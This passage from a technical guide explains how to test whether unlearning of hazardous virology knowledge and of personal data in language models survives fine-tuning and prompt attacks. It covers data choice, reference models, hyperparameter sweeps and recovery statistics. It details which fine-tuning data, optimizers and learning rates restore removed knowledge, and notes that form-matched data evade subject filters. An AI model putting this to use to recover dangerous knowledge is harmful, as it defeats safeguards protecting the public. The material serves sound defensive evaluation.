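For the invented birthdays, the ratio was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the base model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would account for about 25 of those 35 points. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. They recommend testing on facts from the original training, since a method can do well on facts added late and fail on the rest. A good result on *TOFU*, which also adds its fictional authors by fine-tuning, is therefore weak evidence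 that a method can remove virology knowledge. It is more relevant to case B, where the records were also added late.

The test could miss surviving knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because training on some facts might not bring back the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only its earlier layers, then made it unlearn some by changing only the later ones, while training it to keep other birthdays of the same kind. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. They are unsure how well this artificial case represents natural ones. The test also needs knowledge that can be divided into independent halves, so it cannot measure the removal of a skill such as programming.

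In case A, the claim refers to 400 held-out questions, which leaves 600 of the company's 1,000 for fine-tuning. Its biologists should keep all the questions about one virus, or from one paper, on the same side of the split rather than assign questions individually, because two questions about the same viral protein may share an answer. Deeb and Roger removed such overlaps from WMDP, and they grouped MMLU's subjects into ten broad categories before splitting them. Otherwise, the model may learn the held-out material from closely related training data, as the genome model Evo 2 did when it relearned a held-back species from its close relatives within 50 steps.

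### Five kinds of fine-tuning data

No single dataset can represent everything that might happen to a model after release. The table gives examples of what the company in case A could use, inferred from the experiments described below.

| Fine-tuning data | Example for case A | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the forget set | The 600 accessible questions, alone and mixed with general biology | An attacker who already has some of the removed material |
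| Related public text | Textbook chapters on viruses and immunity, without the held-out answers | An attacker who collects what is freely available |
| Text of similar sentence form | Questions with the same layout about plant diseases or car engines | An accident, or an attacker avoiding a content filter |
| Ordinary customer data | Maths problems, support conversations, news articles to classify | A user with no interest in virology |
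| Unrelated text | Encyclopaedia articles or *Lorem ipsum* filler | The effect of further training by itself |

In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of training data matters. They unlearned WMDP's hazardous material from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on six everyday tasks, including school maths, sorting news articles and judging whether film reviews were positive. In a separate attack, they trained it on 60 examples from the forget set. All scores are accuracy on the hazardous questions, and the scores after everyday fine-tuning are averaged over the six tasks and three points during training.

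| Model | Before fine-tuning | After everyday tasks | After 60 forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64% | 63% | not reported |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| RMU hardened with maths problems | 32% | 35% | 46% |

Fine-tuning on everyday tasks undid most of RMU's effect but only a third of NPO's, while fine-tuning on the forget-set examples undid both completely. A developer who tried only customer data would have thought that most of NPO's effect survived fine-tuning. The last row is Wang and colleagues' own defence, which adds a penalty during unlearning to make the model less sensitive to fine-tuning on maths problems. It also worked well against fine-tuning on the other five tasks, but less well against the forget set. Anyone testing a hardened model should therefore include data that the hardening did not use.

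NPO did not always resist relearning from everyday data. Using it to unlearn a set of BBC news articles lowered a model's score for reciting them from 58.4 to 2.5, but fine-tuning the model on short pronoun puzzles brought the score back to 57.3.

Mixtures of training data are worth testing in a separate run. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the strongest attack used forget-set and retain-set text together, while training on either one alone, or on a paraphrase of the forget set, recovered little. This may be partly because the retain-set text keeps the model working normally while the forget-set text restores the knowledge, but that is a guess.

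Results conflict on whether unrelated text restores unlearned knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few samples from the forget set or on related subjects fully restored WMDP knowledge, but Wikipedia text did not. More surprisingly, biology samples also restored unlearned knowledge of computer security, and vice versa. If the company in case A removed chemical weapons material along with virology, it should check whether training on the chemistry restores the virology.

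### Sentence form and subject

Testers have limited time, so it would help to know which harmless text restores the most removed knowledge. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) concluded in *BLUR* that text on a related subject does. They measured how much of the base model's original answer reappeared, on a scale from 0 to 1. After unlearning with gradient ascent on WMDP, the score was 0.12. Fine-tuning on text that didn't contain the answers raised it to 0.31 with text close to the questions' subjects, 0.17 with general college biology and 0.15 with *Lorem ipsum*.

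This is the benchmark whose uneven training Yoon and colleagues criticised. In their own experiment on *TOFU*, they tried to recover the names of ten unlearned authors with either other questions about the same authors or full-name questions about different ones. To measure likeness of form, they counted the single-character edits *d* needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

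On a similarity scale where identical sentences score 1, the questions about other authors averaged 0.45 against the held-out questions, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

Training on the questions about other authors recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47, while training on the questions about the same authors recovered none. There were only about ten names, so each one changes the result by about ten percentage points, but the difference is too large to be chance. Yoon and colleagues also gave both sets of questions to a reference model that had never been trained on the ten authors, and it produced none of the names.

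One explanation is that unlearning mostly suppresses the stock phrase that introduces the answer. When researchers gave the unlearned model the opening "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City..." to complete, it supplied the right name about 90% of the time. Answers about other authors use the same phrase, so training on them makes the phrase probable again, and the model then produces the name.

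The same pattern appeared with ten questions about Harry Potter, which the model had learned about in its original training. Text about the characters had little effect, even though it contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Questions and answers in the same format about other fictional characters, such as Sherlock Holmes and Frodo Baggins, sometimes brought the scores back to the base model's level or higher.

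The evidence for scientific text is weaker. Yoon and colleagues took a passage about two human enzymes from WMDP's forget set and replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that one enzyme now had a role in "the orbital shear cascade protocol". About 24 steps of training on the altered passage nearly restored the model's knowledge of the real facts. But the passage still named the enzyme, so it shared the original's subject as well as its sentence form, and the test had only five questions. Counting character edits is also a crude way to compare sentence forms, because by that measure *Lorem ipsum* was about as similar to the Harry Potter forget set as English prose about wizards was.

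When the forget set consists of short questions in a fixed layout, as customer records often do, matching its sentence form seems to matter more for relearning than matching its subject. Whether this holds for scientific papers is unknown, so a tester should try both. Data that match only in form deserve particular attention on a fine-tuning service, because a filter for forbidden subjects will let them through.

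### When a test teaches the answers

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a serious weakness in relearning tests. Fine-tuning adds information to a model, so if the model's score rises afterwards, the knowledge may have survived unlearning or the fine-tuning data may have supplied it.

Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in *TOFU*, ten for each. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before *TOFU* existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. The model had no knowledge of the authors to recover, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental regularities throughout the benchmark. The model might also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, or learned to recognize made-up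 wrong answers. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, but none of them involves relearning.

Yoon and colleagues' reference model, by contrast, gained nothing from fine-tuning on the same benchmark. This is probably because it had to write out a full name, which is far harder to guess than one of four options. Held-out questions should therefore ask for short written answers where possible. Multiple-choice versions are also useful, because an RMU model can regain its knowledge but still produce gibberish when asked to write.

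Feng and colleagues also found that the result of a relearning test depends on the format of the fine-tuning data and on how the tester reads the model's answers. They fine-tuned one model that had unlearned WMDP's biology from multiple-choice questions with NPO, and another that had unlearned it from full texts with RMU. Each was fine-tuned on retain-set material in each format, and relearning generally took fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. Fine-tuning brought accuracy back to about the base model's level when they took the most probable letter (A, B, C or D) as the model's answer, but often did not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially after NPO.

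Feng and colleagues derive two principles from these experiments and from similar ones with optimised prompts. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible. They suggest giving the attacker a fixed "injection budget" and disclosing it, but admit that nobody has a good way to measure how much information fine-tuning adds. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model. A chatbot's users will ask open questions, so a multiple-choice score is not enough. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage for every format.

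A relearning test that trains only on data without the removed knowledge can pass a model that still holds that knowledge, as an experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) illustrates. The experiment used a small model with a planted secret, which an edit was supposed to suppress. Training directly on the secret brought it back in a single step, but any model can learn a text it is trained on, whether or not it knew the text before. When the edited model was instead trained on background text without the secret, it never gave the secret a probability above 0.26% in 50 steps, yet a probe of its activations could still identify the secret perfectly.

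A real attacker has no reason to limit the information in their fine-tuning data, so testers need a way to use strong data and still distinguish relearned knowledge from knowledge the data taught the model.

### Giving other models the same fine-tuning

A reference model helps testers separate relearned knowledge from what the fine-tuning taught, because any gain it makes on the held-out questions must come from the fine-tuning. In the earlier example of the recovery fraction, the reference model scored 30% after fine-tuning and the unlearned model scored 36%. Suppose both had scored 25% beforehand. The reference model's gain shows that fine-tuning taught five of the 11 points the unlearned model gained, so at most six were relearned. Without a reference model, the testers would report all 11 as relearned.

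The base model needs the same fine-tuning, to show how well a model that kept all its knowledge scores after the attack. Fine-tuning can damage a model, so if the base model's score also collapses, a low score from the unlearned model is not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

Deeb and Roger ran a control of this kind for their invented birthdays. They fine-tuned an ordinary Llama 3 that had never been taught the birthdays, and its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%. That is a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but picking the best of several runs tends to raise a score. They had no reference model for the other three sets, which is a real gap in the study. The gap matters less for event years, which are very hard to infer from one another, but learning to answer questions in one area of biology may well help a model answer questions in another.

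Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one also works when testers cannot avoid showing the models some forgotten material. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gave unlearned and retrained models the same five forgotten examples. Models from two unlearning methods reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than the retrained models, so they had a head start that did not come from the examples.

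Training a reference model takes little compute if the data was added late in training, as in case B. Some benchmarks also supply a reference model: *SHRED* (2026) lists *TOFU*, MUSE (news articles and Harry Potter books) and Hubble, but not RWKU, which covers real famous people. If the knowledge is spread through the original training data, training a reference model takes as much compute as training the model itself. Hu and colleagues add in *BLUR* that a developer may be unable to tell which documents gave the model the knowledge, and so would not know what to leave out.

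### Substitutes for a reference model

Developers can plant invented facts in the training data before they train a model. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with invented biographies, book passages and test questions added, each inserted up to 256 times. They also left some items, chosen at random, out of the second model's data. Leaving items out helps a developer who can train only one model, because the model's score on the omitted facts shows how much guessing and the test itself contribute to its score on the planted ones.

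Wei and colleagues tried to remove half of the most repeated biographies and passages from their largest model. Even before any attempt at relearning, none of three methods, including RMU, brought the model to the reference model's level on that half without harming its performance on the other half.

Planted facts have two weaknesses. A developer has to insert them before training, because Deeb and Roger found that facts added later by fine-tuning may be easier to remove. They may also be memorised more or less strongly than the real target. In the Hubble models, memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training data, and models could forget text that appeared only early in training. A biography repeated 256 times is therefore a poor substitute for a detail from one virology paper. Planting facts at several frequencies would reduce this problem but not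 remove it.

Another substitute is a smaller pair of models, one trained with the forget set and one without. The developer applies unlearning to the first and uses the second as the reference. By the earlier cost estimate, training two 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each would cost about $1,700. This gives a proper recovery fraction, but only for the small model. A model that small may contain so little knowledge of virology that there is hardly any to remove, and a method that works on it may not work on a model eight times the size.

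The company in case A plans to use a full-sized model trained on less text, with the virology filtered out. This stand-in will probably score lower than a true reference model because of its smaller training set. If it scores 25% where the true one would score 30%, an unlearned model at 36% and a base model at 60% give a recovery fraction of 31% instead of 20%. The error is cautious, but it could make the company reject a model that meets its claim. Training a second stand-in on the same text with the virology left in would show how much of the difference between the base model and the first stand-in is due to virology and how much to the smaller training set.

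The last option is a model trained before the data existed, such as Phi-1.5 in Feng and colleagues' experiment. For records added late in training, the developer can use the checkpoint saved just before them. In case B, that checkpoint would contain nothing about Ms Varga, but it would also lack everything the assistant learned from other customers' conversations, and it might do worse on the test for that reason alone. It is good enough for a quick check that the fine-tuning data do not reveal her details. This option is hardly available for virology, because most of the subject predates language models.

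### Handling hazardous test material

A relearning test for dangerous knowledge produces things an attacker would want. The precautions below are inferred from how someone could misuse those things.

Testers should develop the procedure on proxy questions such as WMDP and use the real questions only for the final runs. However, public proxies may be in the model's training data. In the Hubble models, a single copy of a test question in the training text raised accuracy on several benchmarks, usually without improving accuracy on unseen questions. A model can therefore forget WMDP's questions but keep the knowledge behind them.

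The real questions, the answers and the fine-tuning data should be kept on machines without an outside connection, and only a few named people should have access to them. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that assembling good training data may be an attacker's main obstacle, and the 600 accessible questions with their answers are a ready-made collection of such data. Researchers often use a commercial language model to write, filter or grade test material. Doing this with real hazardous questions would send them to another company, so the testers should use a model on their own machines.

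The company should never publish relearned weights, and should delete them once it has recorded the scores and settings. The same applies to the small matrices that LoRA produces, because anyone could add them to the published model and get the removed knowledge back without training anything.

Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers release their unlearned models and code so that others can test them, which is good advice for harmless subjects. For hazardous ones, the company can publish its method and overall scores and give trusted outside testers access to the rest. Even harmless fine-tuning data need some care if they restore the removed knowledge. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their relearning sets could help people break weakly unlearned models, but published them because they thought it more important that developers know about the problem. That reasoning is harder to apply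 to a particular model whose weights are already public, because its developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded.

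## Setting the strength of the test and interpreting the result

If testers train too gently, too harshly or on the wrong data, a relearning test can miss knowledge that is still in the model. The company in case A would then publish its weights, and someone who tried other settings would recover the virology knowledge. How much the company can trust a good result therefore depends on how thoroughly it tried to recover the knowledge itself.

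### How a weak attack gives a false pass

*Distance Is Not Enough* gives the clearest example, a mixed attack in which fine-tuning on forget-set and retain-set text together recovered far more than fine-tuning on either alone. In one version, the researchers took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from which RMU had removed a tenth of *TOFU*'s authors and fine-tuned it for one pass through the retain set, the forget set or both. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete by itself. A model that needs the first 40% of an answer before it reproduces the rest exactly scores 0.6.

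| Fine-tuning data | RMU model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| Retain set | 0.058 | 0.064 |
| Forget set | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Both | 0.810 | 0.075 |

Testers who trained the models on either set alone would have concluded that the RMU model was as hard to restore as a reference model. The forget set contains the answers, so this test breaks the rule about held-out facts, but the reference model was trained on the same data and stayed at 0.075.

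The mixture may recover more partly because training on it takes more steps. The forget set holds only a tenth of the data, so one pass through both sets takes about ten times as many steps as one through the forget set alone. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because a pass through the retain set is nearly as long and recovered almost nothing.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had just as large an effect. The next table shows extraction strength for a 1-billion-parameter model after one pass through both sets.

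| Learning rate | RMU model | NPO model | Reference model | General ability of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.581 |
| 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.062 | 0.584 |
| 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.068 | 0.587 |
| 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.103 | 0.592 |
| 0.00005 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.135 | 0.550 |
| 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.109 | 0.445 |

At the lowest learning rate, neither unlearned model regained much of the removed knowledge. Doubling that rate raised the RMU model's score almost tenfold. At the highest rate, training damaged the models so badly that recovery fell again. The most effective rate was 0.00002 for RMU and 0.00005 for NPO, so a rate tuned on one model may be too low for another.

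The researchers also varied the optimizer, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest one, recovered almost nothing from any unlearned model. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, damaged all of them. Adagrad raised the RMU model to 0.597 without harming its general ability. *Distance Is Not Enough* concludes that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate, but the experiment can't establish this because every optimizer ran at the same learning rate, 0.0001. SGD usually needs a much higher rate than AdamW, so this rate was probably too low for it.

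The result of a test can even depend on chance. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two defences whose developers had reported strong resistance to fine-tuning. The developers of one, RepNoise, had reported that it kept a model refusing over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They had turned off shuffling of the training data, so every attack used the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, repeated the attack with five random seeds, and found that changing the seed could be enough to break the defence.

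The other defence, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, was meant to unlearn WMDP knowledge. Its developers had tested it against 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long, but it too failed under different seeds. Most of these attacks were variations on one kind of fine-tuning, so the test was narrower than it looked. Qi and colleagues saw similarly large changes in results when they used different training software, slightly adjusted the fine-tuning settings or slightly changed the prompt template.

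### Designing the sweep

Testers can guard against these problems by running a sweep, a series of attacks that covers a range of settings. The sweep below is an inference from these results and the earlier relearning experiments.

| Setting | What to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | At least five values, extended until the lowest recovers nothing and the highest damages the model | The effective range can be narrow and differs between methods |
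| Optimizer | AdamW and Adagrad, each with its own range of learning rates | A rate that suits one may be useless with another |
| Steps | From 30 to 10,000, roughly tripling each time | Some removals fail within 30 steps, and others hold for thousands |
| Data | The five kinds described earlier, plus accessible facts mixed with retain-set text | A mixture can work where its parts fail |
| Weights | All of them, and LoRA | An attacker can use either |
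| Random seed | At least five for the strongest settings, with shuffled data | One lucky run can hide a failure |

Five learning rates, two optimizers, six lengths, six datasets and two ways of training make 720 combinations, before any repeats. A guided search needs far fewer runs. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, using software that chooses new settings based on earlier results. It applied nine attacks to 21 open models and reported the most harmful outcome among the runs that lowered a general knowledge score by no more than 10%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for every model, including five with added defences. These attacks targeted refusals, but the search procedure would work equally well for unlearning.

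The limit on lost ability needs adapting for relearning tests. Hossain and colleagues imposed it because a badly damaged model may agree to a harmful request without being able to help. But a model that correctly answers far more held-out questions than it could by guessing has the knowledge, so a high score should count even if general ability has fallen. If a run scores low and has badly damaged the model, the testers should discard that run and try a gentler one.

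Developers should then report the run that recovered the most knowledge, because an attacker will keep the best attempt. An average over the sweep would include settings that failed and so understate what an attacker could recover. In the learning-rate table, the RMU model's average over the five rates is 0.32, about half the result at the best rate.

The highest of many scores is partly due to luck. Suppose 40 runs were all equally effective and the testers scored each on 300 questions. Each score would have a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so the best of the 40 could exceed the true value by as much as six. To avoid this, the company in case A can keep 100 of its 600 accessible questions out of the fine-tuning data and use them to choose the strongest settings. It can then rerun those settings with new seeds on the unlearned model, the base model and the reference model,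 and score all three on the 400 held-out questions.

The cost of the sweep also limits what the company can claim. By the earlier estimate, an attack of 10,000 steps costs less than $20, so 40 of them cost less than $800. The company has promised to withstand attackers who spend $50,000, but the sweep only supports a claim about those who spend up to $800. The company should extend the most successful runs with more steps and more data until it has spent the full $50,000, or lower the figure in its claim to match what it spent.

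### Low recovery in a damaged model

Some researchers use one fixed attack instead of a sweep, which is a reasonable way to compare methods with less compute. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B using LoRA and AdamW, at a learning rate of 0.00001. They trained each version on 50 documents from WMDP's forget set for five epochs (passes through the data). At four documents per step, that is only about 63 steps, so their 500-step limit probably never applied. They acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more from every model.

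Even this attack raised the RMU model's accuracy on the hazardous questions by 27 percentage points, averaged over biology and computer security. The table lists such gains alongside what each model lost in unlearning and its general knowledge score, which was 65.7% for the base model. DPO is the preference-training method that NPO is based on.

| Method | General knowledge after unlearning | Points lost in unlearning | Points regained | Share regained |
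|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.7% | 27.6 | 27.4 | 99% |
| NPO | 62.9% | 16.8 | 15.9 | 95% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 5.3 | 5.9 | 110% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 31.4 | 0.0 | 0% |

DPO had removed very little knowledge, and all of it came back, so counting the points regained misleadingly makes DPO look nearly five times as resistant as RMU. The gradient ascent model's general knowledge score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because it could no longer answer questions on any subject, its apparently perfect resistance doesn't show whether it still knew any biology.

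Such a model may still hold the knowledge. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied gradient ascent to another model, Zephyr-7B, the general knowledge score fell to a similar level, yet the same attack restored 16.5 points, more than half of what unlearning had removed. In a more extreme case from *Distance Is Not Enough*, gradient ascent on a tenth of the *TOFU* authors reduced a small Llama model's general ability to zero and its extraction strength to 0.033. One pass of training on the retain set, which contains nothing about those authors, brought general ability back to 0.596, slightly above the reference model's. It also raised extraction strength to 0.392, compared with 0.059 for the reference model after the same training.

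A developer is unlikely to release a model this badly damaged, but milder damage can also hide knowledge. If unlearning has lowered a model's general ability, the testers should restore that ability in a copy by training it on retain-set text before running the sweep on that copy. Low recovery is good evidence only if the model's general ability was close to the base model's when the testers asked the held-out questions.

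### Calculating the recovery fraction

The recovery fraction corrects for how much a method removed and how much the fine-tuning taught. As a formula, it is

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{unlearned}}-s_{\text{reference}}}{s_{\text{base}}-s_{\text{reference}}}$$

where each *s* is a model's score on the held-out facts after the same fine-tuning. The result is 0 if the unlearned model only matches the reference model and 1 if it matches the base model.

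In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 64% on the held-out questions, and unlearning lowers this to 30%. Fine-tuning raises the unlearned model to 58%. The same fine-tuning brings the reference model to 41% and leaves the base model at 64%. Without a reference model, a developer would divide the 28 points regained by the 34 points lost and report 82% recovery. The corrected figure, which uses the reference model's 41% as the baseline, is (58 − 41)/(64 − 41), or 74%.

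The correction is small here because the fine-tuning taught the reference model only part of the subject. If the reference model had reached 55%, the naive figure would still be 82%, but the recovery fraction would be 3/9, or 33%. An attacker would have a model that scores 58% either way, so the testers should publish the three scores along with the fraction.

They also need to state the margin of error. With 300 questions per model, the 95% margin on the 17-point difference is

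$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.58\times0.42}{300}+\frac{0.41\times0.59}{300}}\approx0.08$$

or about 8 points either way. The base model's score is uncertain too, and once that is included, the recovery fraction could be anywhere from about 43% to 105%. The test has established that a good deal of knowledge survived. It can't settle whether unlearning removed half of the knowledge or none.

This is a serious problem for case A, where the company promises a recovery fraction of at most 10%. If the gap between its base and reference models is also 23 points, that limit is 2.3 points, but with 400 questions the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 7 points. Even if the unlearned model scored the same as the reference model, the true recovery fraction could be as high as 30%.

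By the same arithmetic, the company would need about 3,500 questions to bring the margin down to 2.3 points. It would need fewer if it compared the models question by question, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong add to the error. If those make up a fifth of the total, about 1,450 questions are enough. If the company can't get enough questions, it has to promise less. More random seeds would average out differences between training runs, but would not make up for having too few questions.

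A recovery fraction can also be negative, which means that the unlearned model was harder to train on the removed data than a model that had never seen it. This may happen because unlearning leaves an obstacle that longer training would overcome. *UNO* (2025) removed classes of images from image generators, then gave the unlearned generators and one retrained without those classes the same 50 training updates on 20 examples. Every unlearned generator then produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. These opposite results are a reason to test on the real target rather than rely on a method's record elsewhere.

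### Recovery at increasing budgets

A single recovery fraction describes one attack. Testers can plot recovery against the number of steps or the cost in dollars to see how the result depends on effort. *Distance Is Not Enough* did something similar, training the 1-billion-parameter model on the forget and retain sets for up to ten epochs. The table gives extraction strength. Its pruning column refers to the paper's own method, which zeroes the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set.

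| Epochs | RMU | NPO | Pruning | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.365 |

NPO and pruning both look fairly durable after one epoch, but after ten, both models reproduced most of the removed text. Neither curve had levelled off, so even the last row gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover. Every sweep should therefore end with Zloczower and colleagues' check, which doubles the number of steps to see whether the score still rises. A curve that stays flat well below the base model's score over several doublings is much better evidence that the unlearning is durable, at least against the kinds of attack in the sweep.

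The reference model's scores rise too, because the training data included the answers. We can therefore compare the training needed to learn the material from nothing with the training needed to relearn it. If the data were really gone, the ratio would be about 1. The reference model took ten epochs to reach 0.365. The RMU model passed that level within the first epoch, so learning from nothing took more than ten times as much training as relearning. By interpolation between the table's rows, the NPO model reached it after about 4.5 epochs and the pruned model after about 5.5, giving ratios of roughly 2.2 and 1.8.

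The pruned model's advantage is smaller than it looks. Pruning had lowered its general ability to 0.405 before the attack, compared with 0.568 for NPO, so some of its resistance may come from this general damage. However, in a comparison of pruning with RMU at matched levels of general ability, the pruned models regained between a fifth and a half as much as the RMU models. The researchers used the same random seed throughout.

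The cost ratio is most useful for personal data, where the aim is to match a model that was never trained on the records. For hazardous knowledge, the absolute cost matters at least as much as the ratio.

Qi and colleagues compare a claim of this kind with the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The company in case A could similarly report the highest recovery fraction its testers reached, along with the kinds of data and fine-tuning they used and the cost. It would decide separately whether that result is good enough for release.

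### Predicting durability without an attack

Several groups have looked for a quicker measurement that could predict the result of a sweep. One candidate is the L2 distance between the base model's weights and the unlearned model's. If unlearning has barely moved the weights, a little fine-tuning may be enough to move them back.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested relearning on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forgotten data. In the main experiment they unlearned 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They chose unusual ones because a retrained model recognises ordinary aeroplanes anyway, which would hide any difference. Several methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50%, near the retrained model's level. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised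 it to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy stayed where it was.

The methods that had moved the weights furthest generally resisted best. Siddiqui and colleagues also examined mode connectivity. They blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions,

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

and measured accuracy as λ went from 0 to 1. Between the base model and a retrained one, accuracy collapsed partway. Between the base model and the most easily restored models, it didn't, which suggests that those models had never really left the base model's neighbourhood. Distance was the better predictor of the two. One method designed to create such a collapse succeeded, but it moved the weights only a little and resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further. There was also a cost, since the most resistant methods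 had the lowest accuracy on new images.

Neither measure worked well for language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model, which moved its weights almost as far as pruning did. The model's accuracy on WMDP's security questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the noise had removed almost no knowledge, yet a tester who looked only at distance would have rated this model among the most durable. Mode connectivity was even less useful. The researchers computed it for 42 models unlearned from *TOFU* by pruning and three other methods, and found no collapse between any of them and the base model, so they could not use it to rank the models.

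The same paper proposes the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), which takes into account where the changes are:

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal{F},D)-\cos(\mathcal{R},D)$$

*D* lists the squared change in each weight. 𝓕 lists how important each weight is for the forget set relative to the retain set, and 𝓡 lists the reverse. The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the most important weights. The reasoning is that fine-tuning can only alter a weight whose input is active on the training text, so if unlearning has changed weights whose inputs are active only on forgotten material, training on other text will leave those changes intact. The researchers acknowledge that this argument is weaker once an attacker has some of the forgotten material.

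Computing the gap took 25 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter model, while the shortest attack took about half an hour. Across 30 unlearned models, the gap had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge regained, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The correlation for distance was −0.36. But the gap mostly separates pruning from methods that adjust all the weights slightly. Among four of these methods, RMU had the highest average gap on both sizes of model, which should have made it the most durable, but it regained the most knowledge. A developer who used the gap to choose between RMU and NPO would have picked the less durable method.

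Ataee and Triantafillou measured how much unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to small shifts in its weights when it processes the forget set. Among the eight models that unlearning had not wrecked, the size of this change had a correlation of 0.76 with the amount of relearning. But the correlation depends on three models that had hardly changed and so had nothing to regain. Among the other five, DPO had the largest change but the least relearning. The evaluation also took two to three hours per model, considerably longer than an attack of about 63 steps should take.

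*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) proposes a measure of how slowly a model relearns. The tester trains the unlearned model on the forget set, records at every step how far its error is above the lowest it can reach, and adds up these gaps. A high total means slow relearning. The measure condenses a whole relearning curve into one number, so it can help developers report a relearning attack, but they still have to run the attack.

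It also needs the same checks as any other test. In Tran and Woo's experiments on image classifiers, the existing method SALUN got a high total, but in one experiment its accuracy on the retain set was 57%, compared with 93% for a retrained model. Their own methods, designed to maximise the delay, did well when the attacker used plain gradient descent. Tran and Woo had to switch to the Adam optimizer for the image generator Stable Diffusion, where adding their techniques to existing methods made relearning faster. A developer who reports the delay should therefore give it for the optimizer that relearned fastest.

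## Testing by prompts, repeated sampling and compressed copies

A company that runs a model on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning still has reason to test whether removed knowledge can be recovered, even though nobody outside can train the model. Users can rephrase a question, ask it hundreds of times or pretend to be entitled to the answer. The company may also serve a compressed copy whose weights differ slightly from the ones it tested. Published tests of these routes have found a lot of leakage, although some of it looks much smaller when compared with a reference model.

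### Adversarial prompts

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared six unlearning methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Microsoft Research publicised it in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026). The researchers fine-tuned the model on all 200 *TOFU* authors, then made it unlearn some of them. NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers) change the model itself, while ICUL and SPUL only add material to the prompt.

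The results were judged by standard scores. Forget quality measures how similarly the unlearned model and a reference model behave on the forget set. In *TOFU* it is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the probabilities the two models assign to right answers relative to wrong ones. Model utility combines scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. Privacy leakage uses membership inference to check whether the forgotten examples can still be detected as training data, and is best near zero.

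Gupta and colleagues excluded the prompt-based methods because their forget quality was 0.006 or less when they had to suppress 20 authors. They attacked the other four methods, each used to unlearn two authors covered by 40 questions in total. A second language model wrote prompts in eight styles, including role-play, claims of authority and text to complete, and revised those that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and an attack succeeded if the score was above 0.2.

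| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Privacy leakage | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
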